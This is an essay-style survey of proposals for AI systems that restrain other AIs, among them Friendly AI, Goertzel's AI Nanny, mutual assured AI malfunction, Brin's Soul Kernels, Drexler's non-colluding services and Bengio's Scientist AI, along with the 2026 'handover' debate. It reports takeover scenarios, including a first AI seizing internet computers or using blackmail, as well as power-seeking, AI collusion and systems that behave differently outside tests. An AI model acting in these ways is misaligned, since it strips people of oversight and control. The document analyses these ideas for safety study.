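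Patrick Salsbury, a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, liked the Lifeboat Foundation's interest in space travel. But in Salsbury, *Lifeboat Foundation overstating nanotech dangers*, he called its talk of "inevitable" grey goo alarmist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson turned down a place on the foundation's scientific advisory board. He explained in Aaronson, *Missing the boat*, that he was sceptical of predictions about specific future technologies, especially the kind a science fiction writer would imagine.

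The fund's first goal, much cheaper than lasers, was to pay for a 30,000-dollar study of whether replicators could work outdoors at all. Freitas explained in *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"* that the reactions for building diamond parts atom by atom seemed extremely reliable at about −190 °C. A desktop factory could contain a refrigerator, but in a replicator working at room temperature, other reactions might compete with these and put atoms in the wrong place. A single misplaced atom could ruin the copy, and a microscopic replicator would have no room for spare production lines or for checking every step.

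If Freitas is right, diamond replicators would fail in the open even with no shield to stop them, and people could still have the factories. The result would not cover replicators made of other materials, and living bacteria already copy themselves at room temperature using different chemistry. The study was still good value, because it cost less than a car and might have removed a large part of the danger.

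As of 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler, an artificial replicator that can live on natural materials, or an active shield. In January 2026 the Lifeboat Foundation still listed NanoShield among its current programmes, as version 0.90.2.13.

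## Proposals for one safe AI that stops unsafe ones

Drexler wanted whoever built the first assemblers to hold off rivals while developing a defence. Several writers on artificial intelligence have proposed giving a similar job to the first very capable AI. If it were safe, it would prevent anyone from building a dangerous one.

### Good's condition

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, expected machines to become scientists and then political advisers. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he suggested teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one, after which science would develop explosively. He wanted there to be eventually only one of these "oracles", controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built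 one first, he expected the two machines to hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to join together. He called this "a possible route to world government" and guessed that it would happen in 1978.

Four years later, D. F. Jones used almost the same event as the disaster in *Colossus*. Good did not explain how the United Nations would control the combined machine, which would only make suggestions. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) doubt that a machine's advice would remain only advice. They cite a worry that as doctors come to trust APACHE, a program that advises them, they may act on its recommendations automatically and find them increasingly hard to challenge. An official who always follows the machine also has an excuse when something goes wrong.

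In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, where Good claimed that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

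The condition is a little circular. A machine trying to escape control could also offer advice about control, and people who needed the advice would struggle to judge it. They might manage, since checking a plan is often easier than devising one, but they would have to solve part of the control problem before asking the machine for help.

Good later became much gloomier. In an autobiographical note of 1998, quoted in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

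### Friendly AI and the advantage of being first

Yudkowsky tried to work out what a machine would need to be like for people to rely on it as Good had hoped. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) uses "Friendly" as a technical term for AI systems that are advanced enough to make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them, whether or not the systems have a friendly manner.

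Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its goals as its current best guess about what Friendliness is, and its programmers' corrections as evidence that the guess was wrong. This would give it a reason to accept the corrections. Williamson's humanoids, by contrast, had to stop Sledge from correcting the Prime Directive.

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a safe AI should try to work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would agree they wanted "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. Sotala and Yampolskiy find the idea vague. On one reading, the AI would have to model everyone on Earth and how their values would change as they argued with one another and became wiser. They add that the AI would have to behave safely long before it finished the calculation, or it could do great damage in the meantime.

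In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky explained why the first such AI might matter more than all the later ones. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to k further improvements of the same size. If k is 0.99, the process dies out after about 100 improvements, including the first. If k is 1.01, the process keeps growing, and the thousandth round is about 21,000 times as large as the first. A small difference between two projects could therefore become enormous, and quickly if each round is short.

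Yudkowsky's argument for building a Friendly AI first assumes that the first AI to pass some threshold of ability could wipe out humanity if it were not Friendly, but if it were Friendly, could prevent a hostile AI from coming into being or doing harm. He described several ways this first AI might keep its lead. It might become far more intelligent before anyone else's AI began to improve itself, or develop nanotechnology a few hours ahead of a rival and disable the rival's research. It might also take over most of the internet's computers and then slow other projects through economic pressure, blackmail or persuasion.

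Some of these methods would be crimes if a person used them. Yudkowsky's 2001 book also describes a milder arrangement, the "Sysop scenario", named after a computer network's system operator. A Friendly superintelligence would control matter much as an operating system controls a computer. People could do as they liked with their share of it, but nobody could use it to harm someone against their will. This would prevent all violence, including by dangerous AIs, and nobody could opt out.

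The plan is attractive because it needs little cooperation. A voluntary ban on dangerous AI fails if one capable group ignores it, and an enforced ban needs the support of most of the powerful countries. One competent team could build a Friendly AI with a decisive lead, although that team has to solve a harder problem than its rivals, who only have to build an AI that works.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

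The American AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought Friendly AI was far beyond what scientists could build soon. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), he proposed a less intelligent machine to protect people from themselves and their technology for a while. People would use that time to work out how to bring about a good "Singularity", a period when machines far more intelligent than people transform the world. He chose the name because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves.

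The Nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, control a huge force of robots, and connect to robot factories, self-driving cars and the systems that run people's homes. Its programmers would give it these goals:

- Do not change the built-in goals.
- Do not increase its own general intelligence rapidly.
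- Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, housing and computers.
- Prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
- Do nothing that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
- Listen to intelligent, thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

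Some of these goals are hard to reconcile. The Nanny has to prevent threatening technologies, but it also has to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, which somebody has to develop under its supervision. The majority rule offers little protection to a minority, and it lets the Nanny act in secret as long as it predicts that most people would not mind. Because the Nanny hands over to another machine, people get their control back only if the next AI gives it to them.

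Goertzel gave five reasons for considering such a machine. He thought that nobody could halt technological progress, that a small group could do more and more damage with less money and skill, and that people were losing the ability to keep watch. His example of such a group was a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists who join forces with terrorists. He also thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to bring about a good Singularity. His last reason was a value judgement that permanently halting new technology would be undesirable.

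Goertzel wrote that he hated bosses and that the idea of an AI Nanny irritated him, but he compared it to government, as something offensive but necessary. The 200-year figure was arbitrary. One commenter on the 2011 essay asked whether he had seen the film of *Colossus*. In the abstract of an academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), even the handover became optional, because the Nanny might hold off the Singularity forever.

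### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky's and Goertzel's plans differ a good deal in their engineering, but both need something like these four premises:

1. Unless something stops them, people will build a dangerous AI.
2. Only an AI of comparable ability can stop them everywhere.
3. Somebody can build a safe AI of that kind first.
4. It will stay safe once it has the power to stop the others.

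Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would have only about 41 per cent confidence in all four. Being wrong about the fourth premise would also be more serious than being wrong about the first, since people would have built the kind of AI they feared and given it control of the world, rather than a safe AI they didn't need.

### Will people build a dangerous AI anyway?

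Countries have agreed to limit many other technologies, and Sotala and Yampolskiy generally support regulating AI too, though they cannot say which kind of regulation would work best. Goertzel replies that if the United States stopped developing AI and similar technologies, China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity rather than follow its example. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that one country's refusal to cooperate might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They also cite the argument that having more developers leads each one to take more risks, because each expects another to take the risk first.

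Much depends on whether people could build such an AI in secret. It would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, but Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that advanced research tends to need large investments, which governments might notice without spying on everybody.

People who believe the first premise can also help to make it true. Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among AI researchers, wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build very powerful AI as fast as they can. They would then work on its safety until just before less careful companies caught up, and release it. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that this amounts to the plan of people who openly want their own side to dominate, since both groups think that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys, and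 that they should therefore build it quickly. Alexander's plan assumes that the others are racing in any case. If so, a careful company that stops removes only itself from the race. But if the others are racing partly because of the careful company, it has more influence than it thinks.

### Does it take an AI to stop an AI?

Some of Goertzel's critics agree that the world needs machine supervision but want simpler machines to do it. *Narrow AI Nanny* objects that his Nanny would itself be a superintelligence and hard to control. It explores a worldwide surveillance state that uses narrow AI (systems built for limited tasks). Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a less sweeping suggestion by the researcher Carl Shulman, in which machines would inspect each country's laboratories and could report only treaty violations. Governments could then let them in without revealing other secrets.

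Goertzel considers government regulators too slow and unsophisticated to keep up. When asked how the Nanny would recognise a machine more intelligent than itself, he told his critics to imagine a bright person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison fits while the Nanny is supervising people who are still building the machine, but not once the machine is finished and is more intelligent than the Nanny.

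The Nanny therefore has to act early, against people, laboratories and computers, and watching those may not require a superintelligence. The second premise is much stronger if a dangerous AI is already running, because an inspector who finds it can report it but may have no way to stop it.

Inspectors would also need a definition of what to look for. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that nobody has found a clear line between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. A Nanny could judge each case itself, so people would not have to write the definition, but a developer would then have no rule to cite against a mistaken decision.

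### Can a safe one come first?

Goertzel's fourth reason was that a Nanny would be comparatively easy to build. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on AI risk, disagreed. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, they argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI.

Goertzel had already rejected as wholly implausible a stronger version of this objection, which held that a Nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI. In his view, the hardest part of Friendly AI is keeping a machine's goals intact while it makes itself vastly more intelligent, and a Nanny would not increase its own intelligence that much. This does remove one large problem, but others remain. The programmers still have to define "disease", "threaten" and "oppose", and find out whether the machine has understood. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that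 an AI trained by rewarding good behaviour may pass every test and then behave differently in a situation the tests did not cover. Controlling the world would be such a situation, because nobody could try it out beforehand on a small scale.

The builders also have to finish before less careful competitors. One reader told Goertzel that several AIs of about human ability would probably appear at around the same time, some of them warlike, and that the Nanny might not be the strongest. A team that wrongly believed its own machine was safe would also cause trouble, because it would switch the machine on.

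By November 2026, people at the leading AI companies had to consider such questions about real systems. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites an Axios report that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could safely release certain internal models at all. The report was based on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies.

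### Would it stay safe with that much power?

Goertzel does not think power would corrupt the Nanny. He argues that the saying "power corrupts" is about human psychology, because people did not evolve to pursue fixed goals rationally. In his view, a machine designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to replace them with greedier ones.

Even if the Nanny never changed its goals, it could do harm by pursuing them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that extra resources and self-protection are useful for almost any goal, so a machine may seek them even if power is not one of its goals. Goertzel replies that this argument is mainly evolutionary and applies to AIs competing with rough equals, which the Nanny would not have. But a machine told to abolish disease could benefit from more laboratories even without a rival. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that cooperation is mostly useful between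 parties of similar strength. An AI that no longer needs people loses one of its reasons to treat them well, so its good treatment of them has to come entirely from its goals.

The Nanny's builders might also add a secret command that makes it obey only them. Goertzel's first answer, an alarming one, is that the builders would have good reason not to, because other people might capture and torture them for the password. His second is to build the Nanny through an open and democratic international project. This is more reassuring, but such a project would probably be slower than a secret one, which would make the third premise harder to satisfy.

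Goertzel acknowledged that the goals might be imprecise, and that the Nanny might misinterpret even the instruction to consider that it was misinterpreting them. He also imagined someone discovering a fatal flaw shortly after the Nanny had started, when it was too late to stop it. His entire reply was "Oops." Sledge ends up in the same position, but Goertzel foresaw it.

His general defence is that the Nanny only has to be better than the alternatives. Let r be the yearly risk of catastrophe without a Nanny, s the yearly risk with one, q the chance that the Nanny goes disastrously wrong at the start, and T the number of years until people find a better solution. The Nanny improves the chance of getting through those years if:

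(1 − q)(1 − s)<sup>T</sup> > (1 − r)<sup>T</sup>

Suppose, for illustration, that r is 0.5 per cent and s is 0.1 per cent. If people need 200 years, the Nanny is the better bet as long as q is below about 55 per cent. If they need only 20 years, q has to be below about 8 per cent. Someone who expects a better solution soon should therefore demand a much safer Nanny than someone who does not. The inequality also leaves out the freedom people lose even under a Nanny that works perfectly.

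For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy prefer regulation, confining AI systems, building AIs that only answer questions, designing AIs with motivational weaknesses, and enhancing human abilities. They do not include the Nanny among the proposals they find most promising. The Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has since proposed sharing defence among several AIs.

### Deterrence between states

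Goertzel accepted that installing the Nanny would require either unusually close cooperation between governments or going ahead without everyone's permission. If a project went ahead without permission, other countries might well attack it before it was finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued that countries could use the threat of such attacks to restrain one another, without giving any AI that job. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

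Hendrycks and his co-authors called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would want to stop it, because the rival might succeed or might lose control of its own machine. The state could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain by trying to dominate. They recommended making the steps of escalation clear in advance and putting data centres far from cities. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and AI models away from terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage might not deter.

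The plan avoids the third and fourth premises, since no machine has to be safe enough to rule. People make the decisions and can call off an attack. But governments have to see what their rivals are doing, and they may misjudge it. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist James Miller's fear that a country losing the race might start a nuclear war merely because it believed its rival was close to success. Governments might also miss a small or well-hidden project, and if an AI improved itself as fast as Yudkowsky feared, they might have only weeks to notice. Deterrence could give people more time, as the Nanny is supposed to, but it does not show them how to make AI safe.

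### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI companies began to argue publicly about whether an AI should ever hold authority over people. Most of those involved discussed decisions for society in general, and only a few mentioned a machine that restrains other machines.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, spoke about AI's growing control of governments and companies in an October lecture at Harvard. He said the industry had largely accepted this because people thought it inevitable, not because they thought it good, and he urged his audience to reject the idea, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

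The writer Ruxandra Teslo reported hearing much the same from people who build AI. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), she describes "handover", in which humanity survives but entrusts its future to an AI. She quotes Alexander defending the idea. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the goals they wanted, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo asks how people could ever be satisfied of that, and how most of humanity would get to consent.

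On 25 November the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

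Mills quoted two of Amodei's rivals who opposed handing society over to AI. Wang, who by then led AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted people to have agency over the future, and according to Castro he had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

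Amodei answered the same day. Castro quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he believed in surrendering human free will to AI. He wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if a central authority could decide more efficiently. According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

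Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. He had also warned that people may need to limit how far AI develops its own successors. Anthropic had said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September.

Readers of Amodei's statement disagreed about what it meant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), found it consistent with everything else Amodei had said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Jan Leike, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had rejected Ball's description of a silent consensus.

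Mowshowitz also summarised a proposal by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, that comes closer to the older idea of a safe AI restraining unsafe ones. Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use their lead to keep the misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. He thinks this will fail on the present course and would require a limit on how fast AI improves. According to Mowshowitz, Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids handover without being at least as bad.

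## Proposals for many defending AIs and for AI guards

If Goertzel's AI Nanny went wrong, nothing would be strong enough to correct it. Several researchers and writers have tried to design protection without putting one AI in charge. Most propose having many AIs defend people against the few that become dangerous, so that no one system has to be perfect. Yoshua Bengio has also proposed an AI guard, which checks another AI's proposed actions and can block them but has no plans of its own.

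### Moravec's law-abiding companies

In *The Age of Robots*, Hans Moravec (1993), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that robots would match human reasoning by about 2040 and then take over all productive work. He pictured fully automated companies that compete for human customers and pay the taxes that everyone lives on. Only humans would ever have the vote. Each company's software would contain an elaborate version of Asimov's Laws, perhaps the whole of corporate law, with weightings to settle conflicts between laws. Moravec thought companies built this way would have no desire to cheat, though they might interpret the laws creatively until people had tuned them.

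He still expected accidents or malice to occasionally produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals. "Police" clauses in the built-in law would therefore make the lawful companies work together to suppress it, by refusing to deal with it or by force. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make any company that grew too large split into competitors. Other clauses would limit the powers that companies could sell to people, since a customer might otherwise buy the means to attack his neighbours.

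The antitrust clauses matter as much as the police clauses. Among 100 companies of equal size, a rogue company faces opponents with 99 times its strength. If mergers leave only three companies, the rogue faces two opponents and needs just one of them as an ally to outnumber the other.

Moravec's system covers only the Earth. He expected companies to move their large and dangerous research projects into space, where a failed company might leave a research division running with nobody in charge. People could turn themselves into robots, but they would have to give up their vote, police protection and right to live on Earth. In space, the machines would redesign themselves without voters to direct them, and the built-in laws would matter less and less. Moravec suggested that the police clauses might develop into a defence of the whole planet.

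In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 WIRED interview with Moravec, the science fiction writer Charles Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules for robots that had already broken the first set, and that the system seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said that everything would depend on how people created it, and that writing these laws would be the great task of the twenty-first century.

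Moravec did not expect the defence to last. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, the synopsis of his book *Robot* (1999), "tame" superintelligences protect and support people for a while, but the future belongs to "wild" ones beyond human control. He told Platt that machines in space would outstrip their relatives on Earth and eventually want the planet, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless". This didn't trouble him, because he considered the machines humanity's children.

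A difference in growth rates is enough to produce this result. Suppose that the tame machines start with a thousand times the resources of the wild ones, but that taxes and safety laws hold their growth to 10 per cent a year while the wild ones grow by 20 per cent. The wild machines would catch up in about 80 years. To keep their lead, the defenders would have to grow as fast as the machines they guard against, or stop those machines from growing while they are still small.

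Yudkowsky doubted that the tame machines would stay tame. In *Robot*, Moravec wrote that every nuance of a robot's motivation is a design choice, and that its makers could build it to enjoy serving people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted this on a mailing list, Yudkowsky replied in *Re: FAQ Additions* (1999) that a machine could also acquire interim goals that nobody had designed. He added that if lawful companies acquired the same goals, there might be nobody left to call the police.

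### OpenAI's founders and the good majority

OpenAI began with a similar belief that AI would be safer if many people had it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). He therefore thought it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. When Altman, Musk and their partners announced OpenAI that December, its website promised AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

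The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether this would not also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and can together contain the bad ones. He thought many AIs would similarly stop the occasional bad actor. But if there were only one enormously powerful AI, he argued, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

Scott Alexander quoted the interview at length in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) and thought the founders were worrying about the wrong kind of developer. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who does not test his. Dr. Amoral would win any fair race because testing takes time. If Dr. Good also publishes his results, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing.

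Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and people could control it, since there would then be many AIs of roughly equal ability and the main question would be who owned them. But he argued that the plan was also least needed in that case, because a government would notice anybody who had become a quarter as powerful as itself and would step in. Government intervention is a better safeguard against a company than against a government that wants the AI for its own purposes, and the danger of such a government was always one of the better reasons for spreading the technology.

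By early 2024, OpenAI no longer released its latest language models openly and offered them only through online interfaces, where users could not alter their inner workings. Meta was releasing its own models for anyone to modify, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had taken up the argument about the good majority.

### LeCun's police force

In *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, Perrigo asked LeCun what would happen if someone with an urge to dominate built that urge into an AI. LeCun replied that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and that smarter, good AIs would take down the badly behaved ones, as police and armies do. Perrigo pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if everyone could download the same AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy a gun anywhere. When Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun said guns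 were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

That exchange does little to support LeCun's argument. Police cope with armed citizens partly because one citizen with a gun can kill only a limited number of people before help arrives. The comparison holds for AI only if a single bad system can likewise do only limited harm before it is stopped.

LeCun thought so because he expected engineers to notice trouble early. In a half-joking post quoted in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), he compared a dangerous AI to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off, and said that building one would take many stupid mistakes. In a Twitter argument with Yudkowsky in the spring of 2023, he called a sudden leap to superintelligence "utterly impossible". At worst, he wrote, engineers would fail to find a way to make advanced AI safe and would not deploy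 it.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* thought the two men's real disagreement was over how much warning people would get and whether a company like Meta would reliably stop. Others criticized LeCun's comparison of AI systems with corporations, which the law already keeps in check. They argued that the East India companies took over parts of the world, and that corporate law developed through many bloody failures of that kind. The objection is fair, although people survived the East India companies and were able to write better laws.

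### Shares, speed and the cost of defence

Altman and LeCun assumed that good AIs would be in the majority. How large a majority they need depends on the offence-defence balance, the effort a defender must spend to stop a given effort by an attacker. Let a be the share of all AI resources in bad hands, and let each unit of attack take k units of defence to stop. The defenders hold the remaining 1 − a, so they can cope as long as:

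a ≤ 1/(1 + k)

If defence takes the same resources as attack, k is 1 and the defenders need only half of the total. They need 90 per cent if defence takes nine times as much as attack, and 99 per cent if it takes 99 times as much. In the last case, having a majority of good AIs provides little reassurance.

The balance between attack and defense differs from one kind of attack to another. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* describes the fear that "small kills all", meaning that developments such as cheaper biotechnology will let fewer and fewer people do more and more damage. One laboratory can make a new disease, and the defenders have to protect everybody who might catch it. Software defenders have an advantage that doctors lack, because a fix costs almost nothing to copy once it is written.

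Engineers have known since the 1960s and 1970s how to build computer systems that would resist most attacks, but computer owners have made poor use of this knowledge. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann blame the installed base, since an industry worth trillions of dollars already runs on foundations that nobody can properly secure. They doubt that even a disaster would change this, because frightened officials would probably spend more on the methods that had just failed, which count as best practice. They therefore want secure systems to grow up alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers replaced mainframes. They would start with the American electricity grid.

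Having many AIs also raises the chance that at least one of them goes bad. If each of 100 independent systems has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. A single ruling AI would have only a 1 per cent chance of failing, but everything would be lost if it did. If the 100 systems hold equal shares of the resources, the other 99 could stop one rogue even if defence took 99 times as many resources as attack. This is the most favourable case for having many AIs, and it assumes that their failures are independent. If all 100 are copies of one program with the same fault, they may go wrong together.

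The defenders also have to act in time. A rogue that began with a thousandth of their resources and kept doubling while theirs stayed the same would catch up after ten doublings. The defenders would have five years to notice and respond if each doubling took six months, which is roughly the situation LeCun had in mind, but only ten hours if each took an hour.

### Brin's informers

The physicist and novelist David Brin wanted AIs to be ready to act against one another before any of them went wrong. He published this plan in WIRED in the summer of 2023 as *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. Brin thought people kept imagining AI in one of three forms: as the property of a few giant institutions, as a blob that copies itself everywhere, or as a single all-powerful machine like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. These reminded him of feudalism, chaos and despotism. Brin (2023) wrote in *Can dumb apes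 plan for future AI demigods?*, a post announcing the essay, that all three could lead only to disaster.

Brin argued that the only method that has ever restrained powerful people is to set them against each other under rules, as courts do with lawyers and markets do with companies. In a later article in *Artificial Intelligence* (Brin, 2024), he calls lawyers "hypersmart organic predators" whom people already use in this way. He argued that AIs would be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating when people no longer were.

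An AI can be held accountable only if it is identifiable as an individual, so Brin proposed that every AI above a certain level should keep a "Soul Kernel" in the memory of one specific computer. The rest of the AI could run anywhere, but customers and rivals could query the kernel to check which AI they were dealing with. Less capable programs would need a registered AI to vouch for them. An AI that misbehaved could lose its kernel and would then have to find another host that the public trusted, or offer a revised version of itself that seemed better. Nobody decent would do business with an AI that had no kernel. Brin preferred this to a government register because a boycott can spread faster than a parliament can act, and because he expected clever AIs to forge a simple code number.

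The AIs would also earn rewards, such as more memory or processing power, for exposing bad behaviour. People would not need to define bad behaviour in advance. Brin thought the arrangement might keep working as the AIs became far more intelligent than people, but he also said, "I don't know that it will work."

Brin had held similar views for years. A much older post, Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, traces the idea of AIs that hold one another to account back to Moravec's 1988 book of the same name, and quotes a reply to Brin by Michael Anissimov. Anissimov thought it anthropomorphic to assume that AIs would care about an offer to join human society. The rewards partly address his objection, since extra computing power is useful for almost any goal, but that also makes it what a dangerous AI would want most.

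The rewards also work against the rough equality that Brin asked for. If the best informer gained 5 per cent in strength with every case, it would be more than 11 times as strong as an idle rival after 50 cases. Moravec would have made the informer split in two. Two AIs could also stage an offence, where one commits it and the other reports it, and share the reward. To deter this, the penalty for the offender would have to be larger than the reward for the informer.

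### Why separate systems might not collude

AIs could collude by staging offences or, more simply, by ignoring what the others do. Domin meant his national robots to hate one another so that they could not unite. Drexler thought ordinary differences between systems would be enough to prevent collusion.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler returned to the idea of using AIs to check AIs. He expected advanced AI to consist of many systems that each provide a particular service, and he did not think they would have to merge into one agent with one set of aims. Developers could make it difficult for these systems to cooperate against people by building them differently, training them on different information, giving them different tasks, and limiting what they remember and whom they can contact. For example, a program whose only job is to find faults in designs gains nothing by approving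 a bad design from a program it has never dealt with.

The arithmetic supports him if the AIs really do differ. A single report can stop a conspiracy if people believe it. Suppose that ten AIs examine a dangerous plan and each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 97 per cent. If they are copies of the same system and all react alike, the chance is still 30 per cent.

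Drexler's conditions cost money to meet, however. A company that has built one excellent model would rather use copies of it for everything than pay for a second, weaker model to check the first. Agents are also more useful when they can remember earlier work and talk to one another. And systems with no contact may still make the same mistake because their developers trained them on much the same text, which would let a dangerous plan through without any collusion.

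Peterson and colleagues wanted the machines in Drexler's active shields to monitor each other. In their design, automatic watchers look for dangerous technology, keep what they see encrypted, and reveal it to people only when it meets criteria agreed beforehand. If one watcher malfunctions, the others act against it immediately, and they must be able to gather enough force to defeat it. All the countries involved would switch on their parts at the same moment, so that no country had a shield before the others.

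This removes the single guardian machine, but the network as a whole could still rule much as a single machine would. Peterson and colleagues accept that it would have "an effective monopoly of force", and a person who broke its rules would face all the watchers at once. Having separate watchers guards against a fault in one of them, but would not help if the rules they all enforce were wrong. The Foresight Institute text, which describes much the same system, admits that people should be "aghast" at so much surveillance, and offers it only in case people cannot prevent something worse.

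### Bengio's laboratories and an AI without goals

Bengio also wanted several defenders, but under public control. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposed an international network of independent, non-profit laboratories that would work on safe AI and prepare defences against rogue systems. With laboratories in several countries, one laboratory's mistake would not decide the outcome, and no single government or company would own the defence.

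The laboratories would need very capable AI, so they could cause the accident they were supposed to prevent. They would also have to keep some of their methods secret from attackers, which would make the laboratories harder for the public to supervise. Bengio's next proposal was about what kind of AI such a laboratory could safely build.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would only explain and predict. Most companies were trying to build agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. One part of a Scientist AI would propose theories to explain the available evidence, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. People could use it for scientific research, as a guard on other AIs, and to work out how to build superintelligent AI more safely, a job that Bengio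 and colleagues consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

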